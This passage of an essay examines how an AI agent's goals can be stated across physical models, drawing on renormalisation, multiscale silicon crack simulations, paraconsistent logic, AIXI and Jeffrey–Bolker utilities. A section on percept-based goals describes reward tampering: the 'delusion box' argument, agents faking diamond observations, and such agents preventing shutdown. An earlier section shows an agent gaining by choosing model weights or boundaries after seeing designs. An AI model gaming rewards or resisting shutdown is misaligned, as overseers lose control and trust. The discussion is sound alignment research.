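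Repeating such a step many times shows which details matter at large scales. Fraser explains in *Renormalization and the Formulation of Scientific Realism* (2018) that theories that behave very differently at short distances come to look alike at long ones. The philosopher Porter Williams gives an example in *Scientific Realism Made Effective* (2017). Suppose space were a grid with a spacing of 10⁻³⁵ metres. A grid looks the same only after turns of 90 degrees, so its directions would not all be equivalent. At the size of a proton, about 10⁻¹⁵ metres, the grid's effects would be smaller by a factor of at least 10²⁰, and all directions would look the same in practice.

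Decoupling means that heavy particles affect low-energy physics in only two ways. They change the values of constants that one can measure anyway, and they add corrections that shrink as the energy falls. The first effect isn't always small. Manohar calculates that if one fixed the strength of the strong force at very high energy, the proton's mass would vary as the 2/27 power of the mass of the top quark, the heaviest known particle. A top quark 10 per cent heavier would then make protons, and so steel, about 0.7 per cent heavier. Bridge builders never notice this because they weigh the steel. Likewise, a goal that limits a bridge's weight should refer to the weight a scale would show, not to a figure calculated from quarks.

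### Keeping a gas at 300 kelvin

Temperature is a natural latent, so it carries over well between models, but only if the regions being compared are large enough. A goal like "Keep this gas at 300 K" may therefore depend on physics at the atomic scale, even though it seems not to.

The kinetic temperature of a sample is proportional to the average kinetic energy of its atoms. An atom can move in three directions, so *N* atoms have 3*N* separate contributions to the total. Each contribution varies randomly, with a standard deviation √2 times its mean. Averaging over 3*N* of them reduces the relative spread to

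√2/√(3*N*) = √(2/(3*N*)).

At normal pressure this gives:

| Atoms in the sample | Width of the cube they fill | Typical deviation from 300 K |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.016 micrometres | 24 K (8%) |
| 60,000 | 0.13 micrometres | 1 K (0.3%) |
| 6 million | 0.6 micrometres | 0.1 K (0.03%) |
| 10 billion | 7 micrometres | 0.002 K (0.0008%) |

Suppose the owner of the gas accepts a deviation of 1 K. Even in a perfectly controlled container, a region of 60,000 atoms is outside that range about a third of the time, and no heater can prevent this, so a goal that required every such region to stay within the range could never be met.

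The limit also depends on how many regions there are. A litre of gas contains about 16 million billion cubes of 1.5 million atoms each. For a cube of that size, 1 K is five standard deviations, but there are so many cubes that around nine billion would be outside the range at any moment. With 6 million atoms per cube, 1 K is ten standard deviations, and almost certainly none would be outside it. This only increases the width of the cube from 0.4 to 0.6 micrometres. The tolerance and the physics together therefore give this goal a fairly definite smallest scale, around half a micrometre.

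A better instruction would be: "Keep the kinetic temperature of every cube one micrometre wide between 299 and 301 K, as long as the gas is near normal pressure." Such a cube holds about 24 million atoms, and its temperature typically varies by 0.05 K. The pressure condition is needed because at a thousandth of normal pressure, the cube would hold only 24,000 atoms and its temperature would typically vary by 1.6 K, which is more than the 1 K allowed either side of 300 K. Strictly, the instruction should also give a length of time, since a brief enough fluctuation may not matter.

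The agent's models have errors, so verdicts need to account for them. If a model predicts a temperature *T* with a maximum error of *e*, the verdict could be "met" when *T* is within 1 K − *e* of 300 K, "not met" when it is more than 1 K + *e* away, and "undecided" otherwise. If a continuum model with a maximum error of 0.3 K predicts that the hottest cube will reach 300.8 K, the verdict is "undecided". If an atomic model with a maximum error of 0.1 K predicts 300.85 K, the verdict is "met".

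If both error bars are right, two models can't return "met" and "not met" for the same outcome, because the true temperature would have to be both inside and outside the range. An agent that treats "undecided" as a failure also gains nothing by switching to a cruder model, since a larger error only produces more undecided verdicts. Both conclusions depend on the error bars being right. A physicist who used *GE*² as the error estimate for Fermi's theory at 40 GeV would have trusted the theory's verdicts far too much.

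### Which parts of a theory to trust

Effective realism is the view that we should believe the parts of a successful theory that do not depend on unknown finer physics. Physicists already know that their theories fail at short enough distances, so Williams considers it a mistake to interpret a theory, as philosophers often have, by asking what the world would be like if it were true at every scale. Williams would rather believe in whatever is robust, meaning that one can detect, measure or derive it in several independent ways. For example, in the early twentieth century Jean Perrin estimated the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance by several different experiments, and concluded from their agreement that molecules were real.

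Robustness also helps to identify artefacts. To calculate with a theory of quarks, physicists often put it on a grid in space and time. If they do this naively, equations meant for one kind of particle describe 16. Better methods confine the 15 extra particles to terms that shrink as the grid gets finer. Those terms differ between methods, while the original particle stays the same. Williams therefore sees no reason to believe in the extra particles, but an agent that took its equations literally might count them as real.

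Larger things can be as real as the smallest ones. Nobody can pull quarks more than about 10⁻¹⁵ metres apart, so experimenters handle protons and other composite particles instead. *Scientific Realism Made Effective* argues that a theory of quarks cannot explain those experiments unless the composite particles count as real too. If so, a goal about protons, or about a silicon part, is as legitimate as one about quarks.

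Fraser adds that one can apply this method before physicists have the next theory. Realists are often challenged to say which parts of present theories will survive, and they tend to be much better at identifying them in hindsight. Renormalisation lets physicists vary the unknown short-distance physics and see what changes. The most promising candidates for survival are relations between fields over distances much longer than the cutoff. This suggests what a goal written now should refer to.

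Even a fully known theory may not settle which things are fundamental. Manohar describes two theories of a world with one dimension of space, one about bosons and the other about fermions, the two basic types of particle in quantum physics. They are the same theory, and the boson in the first corresponds to a bound pair of particles in the second. Producing that boson would meet a goal of making only elementary particles under the first description but not under the second, and no experiment could decide between them. Whether an outcome met a goal about measurable energies would not depend on which description was used.

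The philosopher Laura Ruetsche doubts that renormalisation can support so much. Physicists vary the short-distance physics only within some space of possible theories, usually quantum field theories. *Naturalness, Wilsonian Renormalization, and "Fundamental Parameters" in Quantum Field Theory* (2018) reports Ruetsche's argument that the results are only as reassuring as that space is comprehensive, and that the true theory may lie outside it. The abstract of *Renormalization Group Realism* (2022) states that the old sceptical possibilities merely "retreat a level".

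One reply is that candidate theories from outside the space of field theories behave as effective realists would hope. *Effective Field Theory and the Fermi Surface* notes that although string theory may not be a field theory at short distances, all indications are that it becomes an ordinary one at long distances. That is encouraging, though string theory is only one candidate. Another reply is that the evidence for an effective theory includes direct tests at the scale where people use it, which remain valid whatever the finer theory turns out to be.

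Ruetsche's *A Problem of Scale* raises a more technical objection. Many constants in field theory have units, so to compare them at different cutoffs, physicists multiply each one by a power of the cutoff that makes it a pure number. In the standard argument, this power accounts for almost all of the shrinking of short-distance effects. Multiplying by a power of some fixed energy would cancel the units equally well but remove this source of shrinking. Ruetsche also notes that the argument seems to explain too much, since it leads us to expect low-energy theories to be renormalisable (a few measured constants are enough to remove all their infinities), but Fermi's theory is not.

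This is a reasonable objection to the standard explanation of why so many successful theories are renormalisable. It is a weaker objection to the error estimate for Fermi's theory, because the *E* in (*E*/80 GeV)² is the energy of actual particles. The error is 0.016 per cent at 1 GeV whichever convention one uses for the constants.

An agent also needs to know less than a realist does. To keep a gas at 300 K, it only has to know that whatever current physics leaves out has little effect on the temperature under the conditions it will create. It doesn't have to know which parts of physics later theories will keep. Ordinary measurements support the assumption of a small effect under ordinary conditions. The objection about the space of theories is more serious if the agent's plans involve conditions that nobody has tested.

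### When the scales do not separate

All these arguments assume that short and long scales can be treated separately. In her 2025 talk *Scale invaders and the ascent of pessimism*, Ruetsche challenges realists who rely on that separation with what she calls "scale invaders", and suggests that physicists should hope to find them. The separation can fail for a goal even in familiar physics.

The step from one theory to another can be abrupt. Batterman's encyclopedia entry illustrates this with the equation ε*x*² + *x* − 9 = 0. When ε is 0.001, the solutions are about 8.9 and −1,009. As ε shrinks towards zero, the first solution approaches 9 and the second goes to minus infinity. When ε is zero, the equation becomes *x* = 9 and the second solution no longer exists, so the limit is called singular. A goal about the first solution would still apply after this simplification, but a goal about the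 second would no longer refer to anything.

Berry (2002), in *Singular Limits*, gives the example of two flashlights shining on a wall. If light consists of rays, two beams of brightness 1 give a brightness of 2 everywhere. If it consists of waves, the brightness varies across the wall between 0 and 4, in fine stripes. Shorter wavelengths make the stripes narrower but no fainter, so the wave pattern never becomes an even 2. The ray result appears only after averaging, which any real detector does because its resolution is finite.

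Suppose the goal is that no point on a wall lit by two steady lasers should be brighter than 3. Every point meets this goal in the ray model, but a third of the wall exceeds 3 in the wave model, however short the wavelength. If the goal instead concerns the average brightness over each square millimetre, and the interference stripes are a few micrometres apart, both models give almost exactly 2. The goal has to specify the averaging, because shortening the wavelength does not make the two models agree at each point.

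Philosophers disagree about how much singular limits matter. In *Theories between theories* (1995), Batterman argued that a third theory, called catastrophe optics, is needed between ray and wave optics. According to the current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on intertheory relations, he thinks such limits are incompatible with reducing one theory to another, whereas Berry thinks they are compatible. Many others reply that real systems are finite and already behave nearly as they would in the limit. In *Emergence and singular limits* (2012), Andrew Wayne argues that the finer-scale theory can fully explain the larger-scale behaviour even when the limit is singular.

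For an agent, Batterman's critics seem mostly right, since the agent deals only with finite wavelengths and numbers of atoms. The wave model explains both the stripes and the average. But a finite system is not always close to the simpler theory. Berry notes that at a fluid's critical point, where liquid and vapour become indistinguishable, fluctuations are connected over arbitrarily large distances. Averaging over regions much larger than the spacing between atoms then no longer produces a smooth fluid. The goal of keeping the density uniform has a definite smallest scale in an ordinary gas, but it has no such scale at the critical point.

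Small-scale events can also have large effects. In continuum mechanics, the stress at a distance *r* ahead of a crack of length 2*a* is roughly √(*a*/2*r*) times the stress on the part as a whole. For a crack two millimetres long, this factor is about 700 at one nanometre from the tip. A mild load on a part one centimetre across can therefore break bonds among a few hundred atoms, and the crack can then spread through the whole part. Those atoms would make no noticeable difference to the part's average temperature.

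The Griffith criterion still works for many cracks because the measured constant γ accounts for what happens at the tip, provided the bonds there break as they did when γ was measured. If a chemical reaches the tip and weakens those bonds, the value of γ is wrong, and nothing in the continuum model reveals the error.

Some goals are about small-scale facts. The owner who limits the number of boron atoms in a silicon part can't replace that number with a bulk property unless the property is sensitive enough to it. In a subtler case, from Manohar's discussion of hydrogen, the weak force changes the atom's energy levels so little that most calculations of them can leave it out. It matters only for those accurate to about 10⁻¹³ electronvolts, less than a hundred-trillionth of the energy that binds the electron. But the weak force is the main cause of a tiny difference in behaviour between atoms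 and their mirror images, because the electrical and strong forces treat the two alike. An agent that left out the weak force when designing an experiment to measure this difference would predict a result of exactly zero.

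## How do scientists combine contradictory models in a single calculation?

Scientists who need several models can run them one after another or side by side. Abraham and colleagues describe an early example of the first approach, from the 1980s. Clementi and coworkers used quantum mechanics to calculate how a few water molecules interact, and fitted an empirical potential to the results. They used that potential to simulate many molecules and calculate the viscosity of water, which they then used in a fluid-dynamics calculation of the tides in Buzzards Bay, Massachusetts. The fluid-dynamics model treats water as a continuous fluid with no molecules, but this caused no problem because the viscosity was the only result it used from the earlier models.

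A crack in silicon is harder to treat this way because the scales affect one another. The load on the whole piece determines which bonds break at the crack's tip, and the broken bonds change the load on the rest of the piece. So in 1998 Abraham and colleagues ran a quantum, an atomic and a continuum model of silicon together in one program. They knew of no earlier simulation that had coupled all three.

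### Five regions in one slab

The simulated slab was about 560 nanometres long in the direction of the pull, 365 nanometres across and 1.1 nanometres thick, with a notch in the middle. Far from the notch, the program used the finite-element method, which divides a continuous material into cells and calculates how far each corner of a cell moves. Closer in, it simulated about a million atoms with an empirical potential. At the tip of the crack, it treated about 280 atoms with tight-binding, a fast, approximate quantum method. The program moved this quantum region every ten time steps to keep it at the tip as the crack advanced.

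The quantum region had to be small because the computing time for tight-binding grows as the cube of the number of atoms. Each time step took 1.5 seconds for the quantum atoms, so treating all million atoms the same way would take one processor more than 2,000 years per step.

The other two regions were handshake regions, where two models both apply and the programmers have to make them match. In the outer one, the finite-element cells shrink until each atom's site has a cell corner. The displacement of a corner is then the same quantity as the displacement of its atom.

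No such correspondence exists at the inner boundary. Cutting the quantum region out of the crystal leaves bonds with nothing at the other end, and their unpaired electrons would distort the calculation. Abraham and colleagues capped these bonds with an invented atom, the "silogen", which is like silicon but forms only one bond. Each silogen sits exactly where the atomic model has an ordinary silicon atom, so the atom at that point has one bond in the quantum model and four in the atomic model.

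### Counting each bond once

The program calculates all motion from a single expression for the total energy, with one term for each region:

*H* = *H*(continuum) + *H*(continuum/atoms) + *H*(atoms) + *H*(atoms/quantum) + *H*(quantum).

Forces come from how *H* changes when something moves, so counting a bond's energy twice would double its force. In the outer handshake region, Abraham and colleagues added half the continuum energy to half the atomic energy. If a stretched bond stores one unit of energy in each model, it contributes ½ + ½ = 1. If the models give 1 and 1.1 units, it contributes 1.05. At the inner boundary, the program uses the quantum model for bonds on one side and the atomic model for bonds on the other, and keeps track of which model applies to each bond.

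Besides weighting the models, scientists have to make them respond alike for the join to be smooth. Abraham and colleagues therefore made sure that silicon had the same stiffness in all three models for small deformations.

A bad join produces effects that have nothing to do with silicon. Suppose a handshake region counted both models' energies in full, including the energy of motion. The silicon there would behave as if it were twice as stiff and twice as heavy. A wave's reflection depends on the square root of stiffness times density, which would double, so a fraction

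((2 − 1)/(2 + 1))² = 1/9,

or about 11 per cent, of the energy of a short wave would bounce back at the edge of the region. It could then return to the crack and change how it grows.

Another effect is the "ghost force", which *Crack propagation of silicon by hybrid tight-binding molecular dynamics* (2004) aims to treat. Ghost forces push on atoms near a join, even in a perfect, unstretched crystal, because the forces from the two models do not quite cancel. Moving a boundary also causes problems. In *Spanning the continuum to quantum length scales in a dynamic simulation* (1998), a shorter account of the same work, Abraham, Broughton and colleagues note that the scheme conserves energy only when the quantum region stays fixed. When the region moves, some atoms switch from one model to the other, and their energy can change although nothing has happened to them.

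### A smooth join and a doubtful answer

The slab began to crack when it had stretched by about 1.5 per cent. A crack grew from each end of the notch and soon reached 2,770 metres per second, 85 per cent of the speed at which sound travels along a silicon surface. Stress waves passed from the atoms into the continuum with no visible reflection.

One of the two crack tips had a quantum region and the other used the atomic model throughout, but they advanced almost identically. Abraham and colleagues took this as a sign that the handshake between the quantum and atomic models was reliable, although they added that they might have expected it because the two models had nearly the same stiffness. The match is weak evidence that the crack was realistic, since a quantum region that had no effect would have given the same result, and later work on silicon found that quantum mechanics at the tip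 makes a large difference.

The published numbers allow a rough check. With a stiffness of about 150 billion pascals, a slab 560 nanometres long stretched by 1.5 per cent stores

½ × (1.5 × 10¹¹) × 0.015² × (5.6 × 10⁻⁷) ≈ 9 joules

for each square metre of the crack's path. That is well above the measured 2.5 or so, as were Bernstein's figures for the first simulations of this kind, and it suggests that the simulated silicon was too hard to crack. The models matched each other well at the joins, but that could not show whether they matched silicon.

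### Winsberg and Bursten on handshakes

In *Handshaking Your Way to the Top*, an essay that dates from a 2004 conference but was published online in 2022, the philosopher Eric Winsberg argues that this simulation joins theories that are inconsistent with one another. According to Winsberg, the coarser models are related to the finer ones by algorithms that people developed by finding out what works, not as wholes to their parts. The silogen is a good example, because no theory of silicon contains such an atom.

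In *Conceptual Strategies and Inter-Theory Relations*, Bursten (2018) accepts that the models are not simply wholes and parts, but argues that Winsberg overlooks the different ways scientists develop handshakes. Bursten distinguishes two modes of handshaking in the crack simulation and traces them to the physics that dominates at each scale.

The silicon program joins its models differently at each boundary. At the outer boundary, both models describe small movements in a nearly perfect crystal, so averaging them makes sense. At the inner boundary, an electron's quantum state and a classical force cannot be sensibly averaged, so the programmers had to find a substitute for the missing bonds. An AI agent probably could not join all its models with one general formula either. Ten models make 45 possible pairs, and each pair used together in a calculation may need its own method.

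The inconsistency Winsberg describes is real but less serious than it sounds. The continuum model treats silicon as infinitely divisible, which contradicts the atomic model, but the program never uses that assumption because no cell is smaller than the spacing between atoms. Where the models overlap, the program relies on their claims about stiffness and displacement, which nearly agree.

### Newer simulations

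Buehler, Van Duin and Goddard later improved the treatment of the crack tip in *Multi-paradigm multi-scale modeling of dynamical crack propagation in silicon*. They modeled about 3,000 atoms near the tip with a potential derived entirely from quantum calculations, and the other 100,000 with a simpler potential. Their results reproduced experimental observations of fracture in silicon, including details of how the crack moves.

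Machine-learned potentials can remove the inner handshake. Developers fit a flexible formula to many quantum calculations and then use it for every atom, including those at the crack tip. *ACEpotentials.jl* describes one such potential. The approach resembles Clementi's work on water but carries over far more information from the quantum calculations. Simulating a large part still requires a continuum model around the atoms, so the outer handshake remains. The potential can also be trusted only for arrangements of atoms that resemble those in the training calculations. This limit isn't at a fixed place in the slab, so a simulation can cross it without anyone noticing.

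The outer handshake can still distort results, as Weber, Vassaux and colleagues (2025) show in *The Capriccio method as a versatile tool for quantifying the fracture properties*. They simulated silica glass, with about 33,000 atoms around the crack tip and a continuum outside. Springs connect some of the atoms to points in the continuum. The program holds the atoms still while it solves for the continuum, then holds the continuum still while the atoms move, and uses the average spring force in the next round. Because one side is always frozen, the handshake region resists movement, an artefact called "motion resistance".

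Engineers use the stress intensity factor *K* to measure how severely a load affects a crack. *K* rises with the load and the length of the crack, and a crack should start to grow at about the same *K* no matter how the glass is loaded. Weber and colleagues found a value of 0.80 when they pulled on the sample, but 0.56 and 0.59 when they bent it in two ways (all in megapascals times the square root of a metre). They suspect that motion resistance causes this difference or makes it worse, since the handshake region moves less in the bending tests. The value of 0.80 is close to the 0.76 from an earlier simulation of fracture in silica, so comparing only those two numbers would have revealed no problem.

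They also compared five signs that the crack had started in the pulling test:

| Sign that the crack has started | *K* at which it appears |
|---|---|
| The crack advances under a constant load | 0.75–0.80 |
| Stress at the tip reaches its peak | 0.80–0.90 |
| The number of bonds at the tip falls | 0.85–0.90 |
| The tip heats up | 0.90–1.00 |
| The crack opens faster than elastic theory predicts | 0.90–1.00 |

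Even the stress peak moved from 0.73 to 1.01 as the measured region grew from 0.25 to 3 nanometres across. Weber and colleagues chose the stress peak in a region half a nanometre across because it best matches the moment when the first bonds break.

Joining the models is therefore not enough to specify a goal. Suppose an AI must keep the glass from cracking and the load reaches a *K* of 0.85. The crack has started if judged by whether it advances, but not if judged by temperature. Both results come from the same joined simulation, so whoever sets the goal has to choose which sign of cracking to use as well as which models.

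### Chunk and permeate

Logicians have a counterpart to the handshake, which Bryson Brown and Graham Priest introduced in *Chunk and permeate, a paraconsistent inference strategy. Part I* (2004). One divides contradictory information into consistent chunks and reasons normally within each. Only a limited set of conclusions may pass, or "permeate", from one chunk to another.

Brown and Priest applied the method to the early calculus and its tiny quantity ε, which is sometimes zero and sometimes not. To find the slope of *x*², one starts in a chunk where ε is not zero and calculates

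((*x* + ε)² − *x*²)/ε = 2*x* + ε.

The result 2*x* + ε may pass into a second chunk, where ε is zero, so it becomes 2*x*, which is correct. The assumption that ε is not zero may not pass. This also blocks the false proof that 1 = 2, because no chunk allows both setting ε to zero and dividing by it.

Martínez Ordaz (2019) explains a drawback of the method in *Applications of Paraconsistent Tools in the Study of Tolerance Towards Contradictions*, in a chapter written with Michèle Friend. A premise is available only in the chunks that contain it, whereas in ordinary reasoning one can return to any premise at any time.

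Friend and Martínez-Ordaz (2018), in *Keeping Globally Inconsistent Scientific Theories Locally Consistent*, applied the method to nuclear binding energies, for which physicists use both the liquid-drop and the shell model. A simplified version for lead-208 needs three chunks. In the first, the nucleus is a drop of fluid, and the liquid-drop formula gives 1,624 MeV. In the second, nucleons move independently and fill shells, and the filled shells add about 12 MeV. Only these two numbers pass into the third chunk, so no chunk contains both models' claims about the nucleus. Adding the numbers gives 1,636 MeV, which agrees with experiment.

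Double counting is a danger here too. The shell model assigns every nucleon an energy, and adding all those energies to the liquid-drop figure would count most of the binding twice. The physicist Vilen Strutinsky avoided this by subtracting a smoothed version of the shell energies, so that only the departure from the smooth trend is added to the liquid-drop figure. The two contributions are then nearly separate. *Liquid-Drop and Independent-Particle Models Revisited* (2008) quotes an account of a formula with seven adjustable numbers, in which the four for the drop govern the overall trend and the three for the shells govern local irregularities, so the first four can be fitted almost independently of the rest.

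The chunks may also contradict each other less than their wording suggests. The review *Emergence* (2025) explains that the weakly interacting particles of the shell model are quasiparticles. A quasiparticle is roughly a nucleon together with its effect on its surroundings, so its properties already include the effects of the strong forces between bare nucleons.

### Drawing the contradictions

The method doesn't determine where to divide the information. Martínez Ordaz and Friend point out that in earlier reconstructions, researchers chose the chunks largely by intuition. They propose using bundle diagrams, which they adapted from work by the computer scientist Samson Abramsky and colleagues.

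In a bundle diagram, each item of information is a point on a flat base, with a vertical line above it. Each line has an upper point for "true" and a lower point for "false". An edge connects points on two lines if both values can hold together. If a path along the edges goes all the way round the base and returns to its starting point, the items are consistent as a whole.

Suppose Aristotle says that everything Plato says is true, Plato says that everything Socrates says is true, and Socrates says that everything Aristotle says is false. A path that starts at "true" above Aristotle goes to "true" above Plato, "true" above Socrates and then "false" above Aristotle. Each edge makes sense by itself, but the path doesn't return to its starting point. One can still reason along part of the path without contradiction, and that part is a chunk.

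The points in the nuclear diagrams represent things such as the liquid-drop assumptions and the experimental results. The edges are directed because physicists calculate in a certain order. For example, physicists have to include the shell correction in the output before they predict fission, and it then stays "true". The liquid-drop assumptions are set to "true" for energies and fission, but switch to "false" when the next task is to predict the spin of a nucleus. Each step is consistent, although the calculation as a whole is not.

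Chris Mortensen considers chunk and permeate a useful heuristic, more suited to finding results than to proving them. Normally, people believe a conclusion because they believe the premises, but with this method nobody believes all the premises together. Mortensen added this dissent to a 2014 paper he wrote with Priest and Benham, which applies the method to a contradictory function used by the physicist Paul Dirac. Dirac's function worked well for decades, but mathematicians still looked for a consistent theory of it, which Laurent Schwartz eventually provided.

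Mortensen seems right about mathematics, but in physics a conclusion can have other support. We trust the figure of 1,636 MeV mainly because it matches the measurement, and that kind of support isn't available for an outcome nobody can measure.

### Scoring a crack across the boundary

Neither chunks nor handshakes specify how to apply a goal to the combined result. Suppose the owner of a silicon part wants as little crack damage as possible, measured by the number of broken bonds. A crack 100 nanometres long runs through a slab one nanometre thick. The first 40 nanometres lie in the atomic region, the next 20 in a handshake region and the last 40 in the continuum. The atomic model gives the number of broken bonds directly. The continuum model gives the area of the crack, which the agent converts at eight bonds per square nanometre.

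| | Atomic region | Handshake region | Continuum region | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both models counted in full | 320 | 160 + 160 | 320 | 960 |
| Each model given a weight of ½ | 320 | 80 + 80 | 320 | 800 |

The correct total is 800, so double counting exaggerates the damage by 20 per cent. It can also change which design the agent prefers. A 90-nanometre crack that crosses the whole handshake region would score 880, while a 100-nanometre crack that avoids it would score 800. The agent would choose the longer crack only because of where the programmers put the boundary. If the weights added up to less than one, the agent would instead have a reason to put damage inside the handshake region, where each broken bond counts for less.

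Weights that add up to one solve the counting problem, but the models may still disagree. Let *a*(*x*) be the damage at position *x* in the atomic model, *c*(*x*) the damage in the continuum model, and *w*(*x*) the weight of the atomic model, which is between 0 and 1. The total over the handshake region is

Σ [*w*(*x*)*a*(*x*) + (1 − *w*(*x*))*c*(*x*)].

If *a* and *c* are equal everywhere, *w* cancels out and the agent gains nothing by changing it. Otherwise, the most it can gain is the sum of |*a*(*x*) − *c*(*x*)| over the region. For example, if the continuum model smooths out a rough patch and gives 120 broken bonds instead of 160, the total for the whole crack can be anything from 760 to 800 depending on the weights. To pass the test of no gain from switching, the agent must not be free to set the weights after seeing the designs. It also must not be free to move the handshake region,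 because the models may disagree more elsewhere.

Weights work only for goals that can be calculated by adding up contributions from each region. Suppose the owner rejects any part with a flaw longer than 50 nanometres, and a 60-nanometre flaw is centred on the handshake region, with 20 nanometres inside it and 20 on each side. Both models cover the handshake region, so each contains 40 nanometres of the flaw and the part passes in both. Averaging the two lengths gives 40 nanometres and adding them gives 80, but the flaw is 60 nanometres long. The agent has to join the two descriptions into one flaw before applying the goal.

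### What an AI may not have

Abraham and colleagues knew roughly where each model would work. They had cut the notch themselves, so they knew where the crack would start, and they placed the outer handshake region far from it. Their quantum region could follow a crack tip, but they left branching cracks to future work. If a new crack had begun elsewhere in the slab, the program would have treated its tip with one of the cruder models, and the error would not have shown up in the total energy.

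Sometimes there is no good place for a boundary between models. The abstract *When Scale Separation Fails* discusses nucleation, in which a new material begins to form from a tiny cluster. Classical models of nucleation balance the energy of the cluster's surface against that of its volume, both concepts from the physics of bulk matter. But in a compact cluster of 13 atoms, 12 are on the surface, so it's doubtful that the cluster has an interior in the bulk sense. A handshake requires a region where both models work, and for a cluster like this there may not be one. An AI agent that works across materials, machines and markets is likely to encounter many pairs of models for which nobody has found such a region.

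The silicon researchers could also compare their simulations with experiments. Physics Today's *Experiments and Simulations Track Crack Propagation in Silicon Wafers* (1999) reported that careful design had allowed direct comparison of observations and simulations of brittle fracture. Such measurements exposed the excess energy in the early simulations, which had seemed correct because the two crack tips matched and there were no reflected waves. An agent that designs a part nobody has built can run the internal checks, but it has no measurement to compare with the result. Although an experiment can show how many bonds broke, it can't show whether the owner would count a rough patch as damage.

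## Can a goal be stated without choosing a basic description of the world?

Each goal so far refers to objects in a particular model, such as bonds, surfaces or cells in a corridor, so changing the model could disrupt the goal. A goal could instead refer to something that all models share. AI theorists have tried using the agent's sensory input, propositions at any level of detail, and computations.

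### Goals about sensory input

AIXI is a mathematical description of an ideally intelligent agent, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. At each time step it acts and then receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a number called the reward. Its hypotheses are all the computer programs that could be producing its percepts. Each extra bit of length halves a program's initial weight, so AIXI favours simple explanations. It drops programs that have predicted wrongly and chooses the actions with the highest expected total reward. Nobody could build AIXI, because no computer can carry out the calculation exactly. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends AIXI from rewards to a much wider class of goals, which may depend on the whole history of actions and percepts.

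A goal defined over percepts still applies after any change of model. One program might simulate atoms and another a continuous fluid, but both output percepts, so the agent can apply its goal to either without translating it. The two programs may predict different histories, but the value of a given history doesn't depend on which program is used. The goal therefore passes the tests of coverage and agreement automatically.

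Unfortunately, the goal is now about the signal and not about whatever the signal was supposed to measure. If the goal is for a thermometer to read 300 K, the agent can put the thermometer in a small heated box and ignore the gas. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau studied this problem with an imaginary "delusion box", which lets an agent alter its own observations in any way it likes. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, sets out their argument. Suppose the box would give the agent the maximum reward of 1 at every step, while honest work earns an average of *r*. If the agent thinks the box exists with probability *P*, choosing the box is worth at least *P*, and not choosing it is worth at most *rP* + (1 − *P*). The box is therefore certain to be the better choice once

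*P* > 1/(2 − *r*).

If honest work earns 0.8, the agent will choose the box as soon as it is more than 83 per cent sure that the box exists, and it can become surer by exploring. Hibbard notes that the argument is not a complete proof. It also doesn't cover every agent, since an agent that seeks only knowledge would not consistently use the box.

Researchers have described the same failure in several ways. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) distinguishes the reward that a judge gives from the reward that the agent observes. A chess judge might give 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, but an agent that has fixed its sensor at 1 observes 1 either way. In an example from *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), an agent is rewarded for the diamonds it appears to have collected, so it feeds itself false observations of diamonds. *Superintelligent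 Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that such an agent is dangerous because its best policy includes making sure that nobody switches it off or ends the tampering.

Goals about percepts also require some interpretation. Some of AIXI's programs stop producing percepts, and Wyeth and Hutter ask what this should mean for the agent. In one example, action 1 always gives a reward of 1, while action 2 gives a reward of 2 but has a 50 per cent chance each time of ending the percepts before the reward arrives. Rewards at step *t* are multiplied by 2⁻ᵗ. If the end of the percepts means the agent's death, with no reward afterwards, always taking action 2 is worth 2/3 and always taking action 1 is worth 1. If the agent instead treats it as a gap in the hypothesis, and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to one, always taking action 2 is worth 2. The agent's choice therefore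 depends on how it interprets the end of the percepts.

Wyeth and Hutter see no strong reason to think such gaps usually coincide with a chance of death, and consider it just as natural to treat them as ignorance. Scientific models support treating them as ignorance. For example, the continuum formula for the stress ahead of a crack gives an infinite value at the tip, so it makes no usable prediction there, but nobody concludes that the silicon stops existing.

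Hibbard proposes to prevent self-delusion by having the agent infer a model of its environment from its actions and observations, and then apply the goal to the model. He uses his own dogs as an example. He couldn't see them as he wrote, but he believed they were resting in the kitchen and wanted them to be happy. A film of happy dogs would not have satisfied him, because he would have known it was a film. An agent with such a goal has a reason to avoid the delusion box, since the box would make its model less accurate.

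But the goal again depends on an ontology that the agent hasn't yet learned when the designers write the goal. Hibbard suggests that the designers supply specifications, such as a person's name, description and photographs, for the agent to match against structures in its model. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps searching. Hibbard accepts that this requires some prior knowledge of the environment and could not work in an arbitrary one. This method is reasonable for finding a person, but a specification of "crack" might match different structures in the continuum and atomic models.

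### Values for propositions

In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, the alignment researcher Abram Demski (2020) proposes dropping the assumption that a goal needs a fixed set of basic states. He criticises a view he calls reductive utility, which treats a possible world as a complete physical configuration of the universe and a goal as a computable function that gives each world a number. If the world consists of quarks and someone values beauty, the function must include a way to detect beauty in an arrangement of quarks.

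Demski's alternative comes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker. In their theory, an agent gives a probability *P* and a value *U* to propositions, which may be about quarks, chairs or anything else it can think about. The main requirement is that values average correctly. If *X* and *Y* can't both be true, and at least one of them has a positive probability, then

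*U*(*X* or *Y*) = [*P*(*X*)*U*(*X*) + *P*(*Y*)*U*(*Y*)] / [*P*(*X*) + *P*(*Y*)].

For example, a silicon part might survive ten years without a flaw, with probability 0.6 and value 10, or survive with a small flaw, with probability 0.3 and value 7. (It cracks in the remaining cases.) The value of "the part survives" is then

(0.6 × 10 + 0.3 × 7)/(0.6 + 0.3) = 8.1/0.9 = 9.

The agent can always add more detail. It might divide the small flaws into those inside the part, with probability 0.2 and value 8, and those at the surface, with probability 0.1 and value 5. Their weighted average is 7, the same value the small flaws had before, so the value of "the part survives" is still 9. The agent could then divide the surface flaws by the number of broken bonds, and then by the state of the electrons. The formula only relates a proposition to its parts, so it never requires a final level of indivisible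 propositions. The theory's axioms assume that every proposition can be divided further.

The usual method starts with the utilities of complete worlds and derives the value of everything else from them. Someone applying it to silicon would have to know the finest-grained physics before assigning a value to "the part survives". In the Jeffrey–Bolker theory, one can start with a value for survival and fill in the details later.

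Bolker (1998), in *The Logic of Decision*, describes how the numbers can come from preferences. If someone prefers *A* to *B*, and the two are incompatible, then "*A* or *B*" should rank between them. Deriving probabilities also requires an assumption called impartiality, which lets us tell from someone's preferences whether two propositions are equally likely. Bolker calls it a "thin disguise for fair coins and arbitrary gambles".

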